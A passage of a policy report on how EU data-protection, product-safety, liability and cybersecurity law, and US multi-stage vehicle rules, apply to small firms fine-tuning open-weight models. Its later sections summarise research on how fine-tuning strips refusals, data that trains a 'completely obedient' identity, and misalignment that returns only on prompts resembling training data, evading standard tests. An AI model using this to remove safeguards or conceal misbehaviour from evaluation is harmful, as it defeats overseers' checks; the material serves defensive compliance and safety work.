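| 25 | Build data protection into the design | The same, plus the state of the art and the cost of implementation |
| 32 | Keep the data secure | The same as Article 25 |
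| 35 | Assess the impact before starting | Whether the use is likely to pose a high risk |
| 30 | Keep written records of how the firm uses data | Number of staff, with exceptions for risk |

Only the last of these mentions the size of the firm. If the company's client starts using the assistant to rank job applicants, someone would almost certainly have to carry out an impact assessment. The ranking might also count as an automated decision, which the GDPR allows only on limited grounds and with a right to human review. In a 2023 case about the German credit-rating firm SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an employer who interviews the top ten applicants without reading the other applications.

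"Cost of implementation" means the cost of a safeguard, including staff time. It gives a firm a reason to choose a cheaper method that works about as well. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines on Article 25 that being unable to bear the costs is no excuse for breaking the law.

The maximum fines are not lower for small firms. For the most serious breaches, the limit is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €400,000 could be fined up to 50 times its annual sales. In practice, regulators adjust for size. Under the EDPB's guidelines on fines, the starting amount for a serious breach of this kind is at least €4 million, but for a firm with a turnover of up to €2 million, a regulator can reduce the starting amount to as little as 0.2% of that figure, or €8,000.

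### The exemption from record-keeping

Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff from keeping records of how they use personal data, unless that use is more than occasional, is likely to pose a risk, or involves sensitive data. Almost any firm that pays wages every month uses personal data more than occasionally. The four-person company runs its assistant every day, so it has to keep records of that use.

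The EU is about to widen this exemption. In late November 2026, the European Parliament approved the Omnibus IV package, which would raise the limit to 1,000 staff. Firms would still have to keep records of high-risk activities, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises de moins de 1 000 salariés* (2026). První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026) reports that the Commission had originally proposed a limit of 750, and that the basic data protection duties stay the same. The Council, which represents the member states, must formally adopt the package before it takes effect, and had not done so by 27 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

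The higher limit makes no difference to a company with four staff, but the narrower exceptions could help it. The Commission's proposal would have removed the exemption only for uses likely to pose a high risk. If the final text follows the proposal, the company could stop keeping records for the office assistant but would probably need them for the ranking tool.

### The legitimate interests test

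A controller needs a legal basis for using personal data. Asking everyone who wrote one of the 40,000 emails for consent would be slow, and many of them will have changed jobs. The company would more likely rely on "legitimate interests", which lets a firm use data without consent if it passes a three-step test. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how the test applies to AI models.

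First, the firm must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. It can easily meet this requirement, because the EDPB lists developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of such an interest.

Second, the company must need the personal data. Using it is unnecessary if a model that involves no personal data could achieve the same purpose. The assistant has to learn how people book leave, and it can learn that just as well from emails with invented names. So the company should replace names, addresses and other identifying details before training, and software can replace most of them. If the company trains on the original emails because that is less trouble, it will probably fail this step.

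Third, the firm's interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people in the data. The EDPB tells regulators to consider how private the data are, what could happen to those people and whether they could reasonably have expected this use. An employee who asked about a train fare in 2023 probably didn't expect the email to end up in a commercial product, and a line in a privacy policy isn't enough to show otherwise. The firm could strengthen its case by telling people in advance, waiting a few weeks before training and leaving out anyone who objects.

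Safety training also matters at the third step. In weighing the consequences, regulators may consider whether a firm has taken measures against misuse, and the EDPB mentions controls on the use of generative models for deepfakes, phishing and disinformation. A fine-tuner whose training has weakened those controls has a weaker case. The GDPR can therefore create a safety duty indirectly, but only when the fine-tuner uses personal data.

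### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. If the finished model contains no personal data, the company can sell or publish the weights without treating them as personal data. However, the law still covers the training and anything users later type into the assistant.

The EDPB rejects the general claim, made by some developers, that weights are only numbers and can't be personal data, because a model can absorb personal data from its training in a form that someone could extract. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract their data directly from the weights or obtain it by querying the model, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the methods that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

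Anonymity is harder to establish for open-weight models. An internal model that only employees can use may need less testing than one that strangers can download and probe freely. A filter on the model's answers could keep it from revealing a name in conversation but wouldn't stop someone who had the weights from extracting it. A model built to imitate a particular person can't be anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice, and the same reasoning seems to apply to adapters that imitate celebrities.

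The company could test its assistant by giving it the first half of a training email and checking whether it fills in the rest with the real details. If it tested 500 random emails and found no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 240 of the 40,000 emails. Testing all 40,000 would remove that uncertainty, but another kind of prompt might still extract the details. As the EDPB points out, passing a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. A small firm can rarely prove that its model is anonymous, so it is safer to remove identifying details before training and assume that the GDPR applies.

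### Building on a model with unlawful training

The original developer's breach can also affect the fine-tuner. Suppose a developer unlawfully used personal data to train an open-weight model, and the model still contains some of that data. A regulator can fine the developer, order it to retrain the model or, in a serious case, order the model deleted. The company that built its assistant on those weights is a separate controller and must show that its own use is lawful.

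The EDPB expects the later user to make an "appropriate assessment" of whether the original training was lawful. This includes considering where the data came from, whether they were obtained through a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more detailed if the later use is riskier for the people in the training data. If the later user relies on legitimate interests, the unlawfulness of the original training also counts in the third step of the legitimate interests test. If the original model is anonymous, unlawful training by its developer doesn't make the later use unlawful.

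For the office assistant, the company might spend an hour reading the model card and the developer's summary of its training data, searching for rulings against the developer, and writing half a page about what it found. That would probably be enough for such a low-risk product, but the opinion doesn't say so. It also doesn't explain what the company should do if the developer has published almost nothing about its data, which is common for open-weight models.

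### Proposals on AI training

A separate set of amendments, the data part of the Digital Omnibus, would add a provision on AI training to the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that firms could use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Member states opposed the new article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the position they agreed on 21 October contains a version of it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

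This would change less than it seems to. Cornelißen notes that AI providers already often rely on legitimate interests, although the legal position is disputed. The company would have a firmer legal basis for its training, but if the usual conditions applied, it would still have to show that it needed the emails and that its interests weren't outweighed.

The Commission's proposed change to the rules on sensitive data could matter more. It would tolerate sensitive data left in a training set after a firm had tried to keep them out. The firm would have to delete any it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the model from revealing them. This could determine whether a company that had missed a few emails about surgery had a lawful product. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' version also allows sensitive data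 in AI training, with new safeguards.

The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the member states' plan "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes. Rudl (2026) also writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that much of the package comes at the expense of data protection. None of it is law yet, so the company still has to work with the existing rules. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

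### Judging "appropriate" measures after a breach

The leading case on what counts as appropriate security began with a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), the media reported in July 2019 that someone had broken into the agency's systems and that data on millions of people were online. One of those people sued for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared someone would misuse her data.

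In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a data breach at Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency did not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate. A national court must first identify the risks, including their likelihood and severity, and then examine whether the agency's measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. The agency, as controller, has to prove that they did. It can't escape liability merely because a criminal carried out the attack, and a person's well-founded fear that their data will be misused can be enough for compensation.

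The Advocate General, who advises the court, had suggested weighing the interests of the people affected against the controller's "economic interests and technological capacity", according to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*. That wording would have helped a small firm with little expertise. In its judgment, the court kept to the factors in Article 32, which include a measure's cost but not the firm's expertise, so it's uncertain how far a small firm could rely on its lack of expertise.

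Suppose the office assistant tells one employee about another's surgery. If the company had removed names, tested the model for leaks and saved the results, it could show a court what it had done and why. Without those records, it could easily lose even if it had taken the same care. This makes the record-keeping exemption less useful in practice, since a firm that relies on it fully may have no evidence of its precautions when something goes wrong.

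### What the GDPR cost small firms

Most economists who have studied how smaller businesses fared after the GDPR took effect have found losses. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

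Most apps have few users, so losing a third of them does less harm than it might seem. The drop in launches matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, and half as many launches are likely to produce fewer successful apps. The same might happen with open-weight models. If a safety duty halved the 2,200 daily uploads to Hugging Face, most of the missing models would have had almost no users, but a few might have been valuable.

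The study lacks a clean group of unaffected apps for comparison because the law affected nearly the whole store at once. In *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022), a review of this literature, Johnson lists the difficulty of finding such a group among the main problems in studying the GDPR. In August 2018, Google also began requiring new apps to support a recent version of Android, which may explain part of the fall in launches.

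In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) compared companies more and less exposed to the EU market before and after the GDPR took effect, using data from 61 countries and 34 industries. Exposed companies' profits fell by about 8% and their sales by 2%. In an earlier version of the study, the fall in profits was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

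We can't tell from these figures how much of the loss came from compliance and how much from lost business. Profits fell by much more than sales, but that could happen even without compliance costs. A firm with sales of €100 and costs of €90 would lose 20% of its profit if sales fell by 2% and costs stayed the same. Some of the lost business may have depended on using data in ways that the law was meant to stop. Neither study puts a value on the privacy that people gained, and Johnson's review notes that other research has found some real improvements.

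These studies also measure the GDPR as a whole, so they can't show whether "appropriate" is a worse standard for small firms than a list of fixed rules would have been. Uncertainty about what "appropriate" requires plausibly adds to the cost, though. Dr. Datenschutz's *Wie werden KMUs durch die DSGVO entlastet?*, an article on a German consultancy's blog, reports that small and medium-sized firms in particular feel overwhelmed by the law. The consultancy sells data protection advice, so it has an interest in that view.

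### A safety duty on the same pattern

Lawmakers could borrow the wording of Article 32 and require fine-tuners to take appropriate measures against harm from their models, given the risk, the state of the art and the cost. The four-person company would have to do little for its office assistant and much more for the ranking tool. A hobbyist would have to do almost nothing for a model that writes limericks, but would have a serious duty for a photorealistic adapter with 50,000 downloads. No developer would be exempt for being small, which would answer Harris's objection to exemptions.

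The drawback is that the company wouldn't know when it had done enough. Suppose its harmful-compliance rate rises from 2% to 5% after fine-tuning. A large firm could ask its lawyers and engineers whether that was acceptable, and repeat the test with more questions. The company would have to guess. Out of caution, it might abandon the product or spend thousands of euros on advice about a tool that answers questions about train fares, or it might carelessly decide that a low-risk tool needed no test. What counts as enough would also change over time, because skipping a test becomes harder to justify as the test gets cheaper.

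As a partial solution, the GDPR lets firms cite an approved code of conduct or certificate as evidence that their security is appropriate, and it says these schemes should take account of small firms' needs. But the schemes took years to arrive. Regulators approved the first Europe-wide certificate, Europrivacy, in October 2022, more than four years after the law took effect. A safety duty that started before its guidance was ready would leave small firms waiting in the same way.

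A regulator could instead publish worked examples on the first day. For an internal office tool with fewer than 1,000 users, for example, it might be enough to run a named set of harmful requests on the original and fine-tuned models, fix any increase in harmful responses above a stated size, and keep the results for five years. A firm could use another method if it explained why that method was as good. Each example would have to state which uses it covered, so that nobody could use a refusal test as proof that a model ranks fairly.

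## How product safety and liability law treats those who modify products

Product law dealt with people who alter other companies' goods long before anyone fine-tuned a model. If a workshop fits a stronger motor to an electric bicycle and resells it, a court may have to decide whether the workshop is now responsible for the whole bicycle. Three recent EU laws cover such cases, and all of them assess a change by its effect on risk rather than by the computing power it used.

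| Law | Main concern | When a modifier takes the maker's place | Help for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumers' health and safety | The change raises or alters the risk in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee | Guidance only |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data | The same test, if the change was outside the original maker's control | Some protection from claims by business customers |
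| Cyber Resilience Act | Cybersecurity | The change raises the cybersecurity risk, or alters the product's purpose in an unforeseen way | Simpler paperwork and lower fees |

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, covers products that consumers use or are likely to use, including those a business gives away. Its definition of a product doesn't mention software, but the regulation covers changes made "by physical or digital means" and requires anyone judging a product's safety to consider the product's ability to learn and evolve.

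A firm that sells a product under its own name is the manufacturer. Anyone else who changes a product becomes its manufacturer if the change meets all of these conditions:

- it affects the product's safety;
- the original risk assessment did not foresee it;
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk;
- it was not made by or for consumers for their own use.

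The new manufacturer must analyse the risks before selling the product, keep technical documents for ten years, investigate complaints, report serious accidents and withdraw the product if it proves dangerous. These duties may cover only the part that the modifier changed, but they extend to the whole product if the change affects its safety. Since a change is substantial only if it affects safety, the duties would seldom be limited to the changed part.

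Unlike the AI Act's one-third threshold, this test could cover a very short training run that removes a model's refusals. But the test depends on what the original developer foresaw. If Meta's risk assessment had said that fine-tuning might weaken refusals, a fine-tuner could argue that the change was foreseen and that Meta was still the manufacturer. If Meta had made no such assessment, a court would have nothing to compare the change with. Schnurr describes a similar gap in the AI Act, whose rules on substantial modification rely on an initial assessment that general-purpose systems usually lack.

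The office assistant is probably outside the Regulation, because employees using it at work aren't acting as consumers. A home-repair chatbot built on the same model and sold to the public would much more clearly be covered. The firm selling it would be the manufacturer because it used its own name, however little it had changed the model.

### Whether model weights are a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. In early December it was unclear how many countries would meet the deadline. In a country that misses it, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company and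 would have to rely on existing national law.

The Directive expressly makes software a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, an AI system's provider counts as a manufacturer. The recitals also state that information, such as e-books or "the mere source code of software", is not a product.

Bare weights are somewhere in between, and the Directive doesn't mention them. A developer could argue that they are a file of numbers that does nothing until another program loads it. An injured person could reply that nobody reads weights as they would an e-book or source code, and that the numbers determine what the running system does. The second argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the question because the law doesn't yet apply.

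The answer matters less once a company builds the weights into a product such as an assistant. The assistant is plainly software, and the model is one of its components because the Directive's definition of a component includes any intangible item. The case is harder when a freelancer sells only an adapter, which the buyer loads at home.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository doesn't by itself count as commercial. A hobbyist who gives away an adapter under an open licence is therefore probably safe from claims under the Directive, though not from those under other laws. If the hobbyist charges for the adapter, or demands personal data for purposes such as advertising, the exclusion no longer applies.

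It's less clear whether the exclusion covers Alibaba, which gives away Qwen's weights but sells cloud computing. The recitals say that a free product can still have "an economic or business character". Some open-weight licences also restrict use of the model, so a court might not regard it as free and open-source software. Even if the exclusion protects the original developer, a company that builds the model into a commercial product can still be liable for the model's defects.

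### An employee follows dangerous advice

Suppose the four-person company sells its office assistant to a new client in February 2027. An employee with back pain is using it to book sick leave and asks whether it's safe to take double the painkiller dose listed on the packet. The assistant says yes. The employee takes the double dose for several days and ends up in hospital with liver damage. The original model would have refused to recommend a dose and suggested asking a pharmacist.

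The company is liable if the assistant was defective, because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. The original developer is also liable if the model was a defective component that made the assistant defective, unless the open-source exclusion applies. The developer would point out that its model refused such questions when it was released. The employee could reply that businesses could be expected to fine-tune an open-weight model, and that a model is defective if ordinary fine-tuning removes its safety training. If the court accepted this, the employee could claim the full amount from either the company or the developer.

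The client firm didn't make the assistant, so it isn't liable as a manufacturer, though national law might make it responsible as an employer.

The employee has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. Hospital records prove the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The original model's refusal is useful evidence but isn't enough alone, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. A stronger argument is that people booking sick leave will obviously mention their health, and that nobody expects an office assistant to recommend an overdose. A "not medical advice" disclaimer wouldn't protect the company from liability, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

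The Directive also lets a court presume part of the case, unless the company proves otherwise.

| The court presumes | If the employee shows that | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Helpful if the company withholds its chat logs |
| A defect | The assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Unlikely to help, since the AI Act requires no safety test here |
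| A defect | The assistant obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Arguable, because a fluent wrong answer may not look like a malfunction |
| The causal link | The assistant was defective, and such defects typically cause this harm | Strong, because overdoses typically cause this injury |
| Either or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the defect or link is likely | Strong, because the recitals name machine learning as an example |

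The employee can ask the court to order disclosure once the claim looks plausible. The company might then have to hand over the chat log, its training records and any test results. If it had compared its model with the original, found a sharp rise in compliance with harmful requests and sold the assistant anyway, those results would badly damage its defence. A company that never ran the test has no bad result to disclose, but it has little evidence to rebut a presumption, and it is liable for a defect even if it didn't know about it. So it gains much less from avoiding tests than it would under a rule that applied only to those who knowingly weakened safeguards.

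### Defences open to the company

The company's best argument may be that the harm came from information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who had a toxic skin reaction after following a newspaper column's mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product under the old Directive. But the assistant generates its answers as it runs, and the new Directive expressly covers AI systems, so a court could well treat the assistant's advice differently from a newspaper's.

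It wouldn't help the company to say it didn't know fine-tuning could weaken refusals. The defence for defects that nobody could have discovered depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the manufacturer knew, and Qi and colleagues published their findings in 2023. The Directive also lets countries withhold this defence in some circumstances.

A person who substantially modifies someone else's product has another defence if the harm came from a part that the modification didn't affect. For example, a workshop that changes a bicycle's motor could use this defence if the original brakes then fail. The defence fits language models poorly, because even a small adapter changes how the whole model responds. A fine-tuner's best evidence would be that the original model gives the same dangerous answer. Even that might not help the four-person company, because it is the assistant's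 manufacturer and is therefore liable for the defective components it chose to build in.

Under the Directive, a modifier takes the manufacturer's place only if the change was outside the original manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control when it "authorises or consents to" a modification. Nearly every open-weight licence authorises modification, so a literal reading could keep Meta liable for dangerous changes made by strangers. According to the recitals, merely making it possible to add a component, or failing to prohibit it, isn't consent. A court might treat a general licence in the same way, although a licence gives permission rather than merely failing to prohibit changes.

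Neither the company nor the developer can use a licence or any other contract to avoid liability to the employee, and national law can't cap the compensation. The court may award less if the employee was careless.

### What the Directive offers small software makers

Suppose a payroll company builds the four-person company's assistant into its own software, and an injured user wins €60,000 from the payroll company. Normally, the payroll company could try to recover some or all of this from the assistant's maker. The Directive's main concession to small software makers is to let the two companies agree in advance that the payroll company won't do this, provided that the assistant's maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the assistant on the market.

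The payroll company doesn't have to agree, and the injured user can still sue the four-person company directly but may get nothing from it if it can't pay (the judgment-proof problem). EU countries can choose to set up compensation schemes for such cases.

The Directive also leaves out much of the harm that a small fine-tuner might cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. Discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses aren't grounds for a claim by themselves. A job applicant whom the ranking tool unfairly places last would have to rely on another law.

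### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices, which can include AI systems, according to Williams and colleagues. According to the law firm BCLP's guide, *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, some provisions apply from September 2026 and the Act takes full effect in December 2027.

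If fine-tuning makes it easier for a hidden instruction in an email to make an assistant reveal everyone's medical leave, it increases the cybersecurity risk and may count as a substantial modification. A model that explains bomb-making isn't a cybersecurity problem in itself. A security patch that only lowers the cybersecurity risk doesn't count as a substantial modification, and small changes to the user interface generally don't either.

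The Act also requires manufacturers to check the components they use, with more care where the risk is higher. The four-person company might check whether the model's supporting software gets regular security updates, search public databases for known flaws and run extra tests. If it found a flaw in an open-source component, it would have to tell the component's maintainers and share any fix.

Free and open-source software is covered only if someone supplies it commercially. Donations that exceed the costs of a hobbyist's project can make it commercial, but only if the hobbyist intends to make a profit. The Act also sets lighter obligations for open-source software stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. Article 24 of the Act, the European Union's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), requires stewards to have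 a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the reporting of flaws. A foundation that maintained a popular family of open models might qualify as a steward, but an individual can't, because a steward must be a legal person such as a company or foundation.

Small manufacturers get less relief. They still have to meet the security requirements, but they can use a simplified form for technical documents, pay lower assessment fees and avoid fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning about a serious security problem.

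### How American truck makers share responsibility

These EU laws define when a modifier becomes responsible, but they do little to help a small firm find out whether its change is safe. American vehicle law has dealt with this problem for decades. Many ambulances and delivery trucks start as a chassis from a large company such as Ford or General Motors. A smaller firm, called the final-stage manufacturer, adds the body and certifies that the finished vehicle meets federal safety standards.

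Most of these small builders can't run crash tests or do the engineering analysis that could replace them. The Federal Register (2005), the US government's official journal, describes how this led to a court case after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) extended a steering column standard to heavier vehicles. In 1990, a federal appeals court ruled that the standard was impracticable for small builders who couldn't rely on the chassis maker's certification.

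The Code of Federal Regulations' *Vehicles Manufactured in Two or More Stages* (2005) solves this with a document that comes with every unfinished vehicle. In it, the chassis maker must list each safety standard that might apply and make one of three statements about it. The table also gives what an original model developer might say in a similar document.

| Statement | Vehicle example | Possible statement for a model |
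|---|---|---|
| The product will comply if nobody alters certain parts | The wipers will comply if the builder leaves the wiper components alone | The model will stay within the limit for harmful compliance if nobody changes its weights or safety instructions |
| The product will comply under stated conditions | The brakes will comply if the axle loads stay within their ratings, the loaded vehicle's centre of gravity is no more than nine feet up and nobody alters the brakes | The model will stay within the limit after adapter training on up to 30 million tokens, with the supplied settings and example refusals |
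| The maker can't say | A chassis without a cab may reveal nothing about crash protection | The developer makes no statement about ranking job applicants |

The chassis maker is responsible for the parts it supplies, the accuracy of the document, and the finished vehicle's compliance to the extent that the builder followed the document. The builder is responsible for its own work and for any departure from the document's limits. If another firm works on the vehicle in between and its changes affect the document's statements, that firm must add a correction for the next one. Navistar's *Incomplete Vehicle Document* (2021) is ten pages long and says later builders can use it "as a basis for certification".

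Agreeing on this system took decades. Courts overturned an early version in the 1970s, and a 1991 proposal to extend it beyond one type of chassis got "virtually no support". NHTSA then brought manufacturers, builders and vehicle users together to negotiate, but some chassis makers still objected to taking responsibility for work outside their control. The wider rule took effect in September 2006. That year, NHTSA refused to consider further petitions on it, saying that doing so would be repetitive.

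If the companies that built a vehicle can't agree who should recall it for a safety defect, the final-stage builder must do so and can try to recover the cost from the chassis maker. NHTSA considered choosing the responsible company itself but dropped the idea, partly because the last significant dispute it knew of had occurred before 1990. It also thought the existing rule gave builders a reason to buy from reputable chassis makers.

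A builder that makes no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can also apply for a three-year exemption from a crash-test requirement, covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It has to show financial hardship and explain why it can't rely on the chassis maker's document and why the exemption wouldn't unreasonably reduce safety. A trade association can apply for many builders at once.

### A similar document for open-weight models

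An original developer could write most of such a document today. To support the conditional statement in the table, it might collect 60 varied business datasets and train five adapters on each, changing only the random seed. At $14.40 per training job and an assumed $5 per test, the 300 runs would cost $5,820. A small firm whose training job stayed within the stated limits could then rely on the result instead of judging the risk itself.

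The statement would be much less certain than one about brakes. Even if none of the 60 datasets pushed the model over the limit, up to about 5% of similar datasets might still do so. Engineers can predict how well a truck will stop from its weight and centre of gravity, but nobody has an equally reliable measurement for training data. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that small differences in otherwise harmless data can greatly change its effect on safety. The developer could reduce some of this uncertainty by making a short test of the finished model one of its conditions.

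AI models also have no equivalent of the federal brake standard. A chassis maker certifies its brakes against the same rule as its competitors. A model developer would have to choose its own test and limit, and could pick ones that its model easily passes. A regulator or standards body would need to set both before small firms could compare developers' statements.

Applying the rule for intermediate vehicle makers to long chains of derivatives would also cause problems. Each fine-tuner would have to update the document for the next one, but many uploaders publish little more than an automatically generated model card. One missing update would make the original statement useless to everyone further down the chain. If the developer later found a mistake in its statement, it could publish a correction but couldn't recall the copies.

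The biggest difference is commercial. The roughly 40 companies that NHTSA estimated made some 556,000 unfinished vehicles a year sold those vehicles, so they could include the cost of testing and liability in the price. Alibaba gets no money directly from most of the people who fine-tune Qwen. If a law let Alibaba choose among the three statements, it could say for every risk that it couldn't predict the result.

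The Product Liability Directive might make developers even more cautious. A document approving fine-tuning within certain limits would look very much like authorisation of those modifications. They could then still count as within the developer's control, leaving the developer liable when they went wrong. American law treats a chassis maker similarly. But a developer that gives its model away has little reason to accept the same liability unless the law requires it or enough paying customers ask for it.

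## What automated testing and repair tools can do, and what they cost

If the original developer won't state how much fine-tuning its model can withstand, a small firm has to find out for itself. Researchers have built tools for each stage, from screening the training data to checking the finished model's answers during use. They have mostly tested these tools on small models and public datasets, so a four-person company might get worse results than the published ones.

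### Screening the training data

The simplest way to screen data is to run each example through a content filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard or OpenAI's moderation service, and delete whatever it flags. This misses harmless-looking examples that weaken the model's refusals.

GradShield, the method from Hu and colleagues, estimates each example's effect on the model instead. The firm first fine-tunes on all its data and tests the result. If the model passes, the firm keeps it and does nothing more. If it fails, the software returns to the original model and calculates how one training step on each example would change the weights. It compares that change with the change that would most strengthen refusals:

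harm score = −(weight change from the example) · (direction that most strengthens refusals)

The dot means multiplying the two sets of numbers pair by pair and adding the results. Hu and colleagues find the second direction from a single harmful request, using the gap between the model's scores for "I" and "Sure". A high harm score means the example pushes the model towards "Sure".

The software then looks for a cluster of unusually high scores, deletes the examples with those scores and retrains the original model on the rest. The software deletes more examples if the new model is still unsafe, and puts some back if the model has become bad at its task.

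To test the method, Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 harmless examples of summarised conversations with 100 damaging ones and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the mixture. They used three kinds of damaging data: direct answers to harmful requests, toxic conversations, and "identity" examples, which contain nothing openly harmful but train the model to take on the identity of a completely obedient assistant. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model carried out after fine-tuning.

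| Protection | Direct answers | Toxic conversations | Identity examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 16 | 75 |
| OpenAI moderation as a filter | 75 | 21 | 29 |
| Llama Guard as a filter | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 93 | 0 | 8 |
| Safety examples with a secret phrase | 84 | 2 | 11 |
| Safe LoRA | 99 | 18 | 62 |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 | 1 |

GradShield was the only method that kept the rate below 10% in every column, and the model summarised conversations as well as it did without protection. The method worked poorly only when most of the data was harmful. With 90% harmful data, the model still carried out 25% of harmful requests after two rounds of deletion.

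Another team needs to confirm these results, because Hu and colleagues designed the winning method. They also added examples meant to do damage to every dataset in the comparison. The company's emails are more likely to contain a few awkward examples, or none, in which case the safety test would be almost the only cost GradShield added.

If the company did need GradShield, scoring the emails would take about as long as one training pass. That would cost $4.80 at the price the company paid for training, and retraining would cost up to $14.40 more. But GradShield needs the weight change for every example, which a service that returns only a finished adapter doesn't provide, so the company would have to rent a graphics processor (GPU) and run the training itself.

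Wang, Zhang and colleagues used their risk scores to rank the examples in two harmless public datasets by how far each would move a model in the "danger" direction. They then trained separate models on groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest. Qwen3-8B carried out 71% of harmful requests after training on the riskiest group from Dolly, compared with 3% after training on the safest. Harmful compliance fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the groups correctly for the 14-billion and 32-billion versions.

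A firm would want to know how much safer its model becomes if it deletes the riskiest tenth of its data, but that would take a different experiment. The scores are also awkward to produce because they require both a harmful and a safe copy of the model. It makes little sense for a company selling office software to build a harmful model first, but a fine-tuning service could build one once and use it to score every customer's data.

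*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads sample rows from a dataset, predicts whether training on them would cause broad misbehaviour, and flags rows to remove. The method needs no access to the weights, and a small firm could use it with ordinary prompts.

### Mixing in safety examples

A fine-tuner can also add examples of good behaviour to the training data, usually harmful requests paired with refusals. If the company added 1,000 examples of 250 tokens each and made three passes over them, it would train on another 750,000 tokens and pay an extra $0.36.

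In Hu and colleagues' tests, safety examples cut harmful compliance from 75% to 8% when the damage came from identity examples, but did almost nothing when it came from direct answers to harmful requests. That may be good enough for a firm that has already filtered out openly harmful text. In a variant, the firm puts a secret phrase before each safety example and later before every real conversation, to make the model more likely to behave as it did in the safety examples. This made little difference overall, and it would not help people who downloaded the weights without knowing the phrase.

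Too many refusals in the data can teach the model to refuse harmless questions. The company could balance them with helpful answers to questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to record sick leave after an overdose.

Mixing in good data can also hide a problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three ways to reduce emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause. All three reduced or eliminated it on existing tests. But the misbehaviour returned when prompts resembled the original harmful training data, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), which lists data mixing among the three methods. The company should therefore write some of its test questions in the style of its own emails, because a standard test might miss misbehaviour that appears only with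 such questions.

### Constraining the training

Other tools limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights. Safe LoRA uses the difference between the developer's untuned model and its safety-trained version as a guide to what safety training changed. If an adapter's change to a layer points too far away from that difference, the method removes the part that doesn't fit. Lisa works during training. It alternates between the firm's data and safety examples, and adds a penalty for moving far from where the previous round ended:

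total loss = ordinary training loss + (ρ ÷ 2) × (distance moved)²

A larger ρ keeps the model closer to its earlier, safer state but also makes it learn the new task more slowly.

Safe LoRA did badly in Hu and colleagues' comparison, which didn't include Lisa. It reduced harmful compliance only with the identity examples, and even there the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across five runs. A different setting for how much deviation to allow might have worked better, but a small firm would have trouble finding it and might not realise it had chosen a bad one.

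A simpler measure a firm can try is lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues raised it tenfold when they wanted to cause more damage. Many services let the customer choose the rate. If the assistant learns the leave policy just as well at a lower rate, the company loses nothing by using the lower rate.

### Testing before and after

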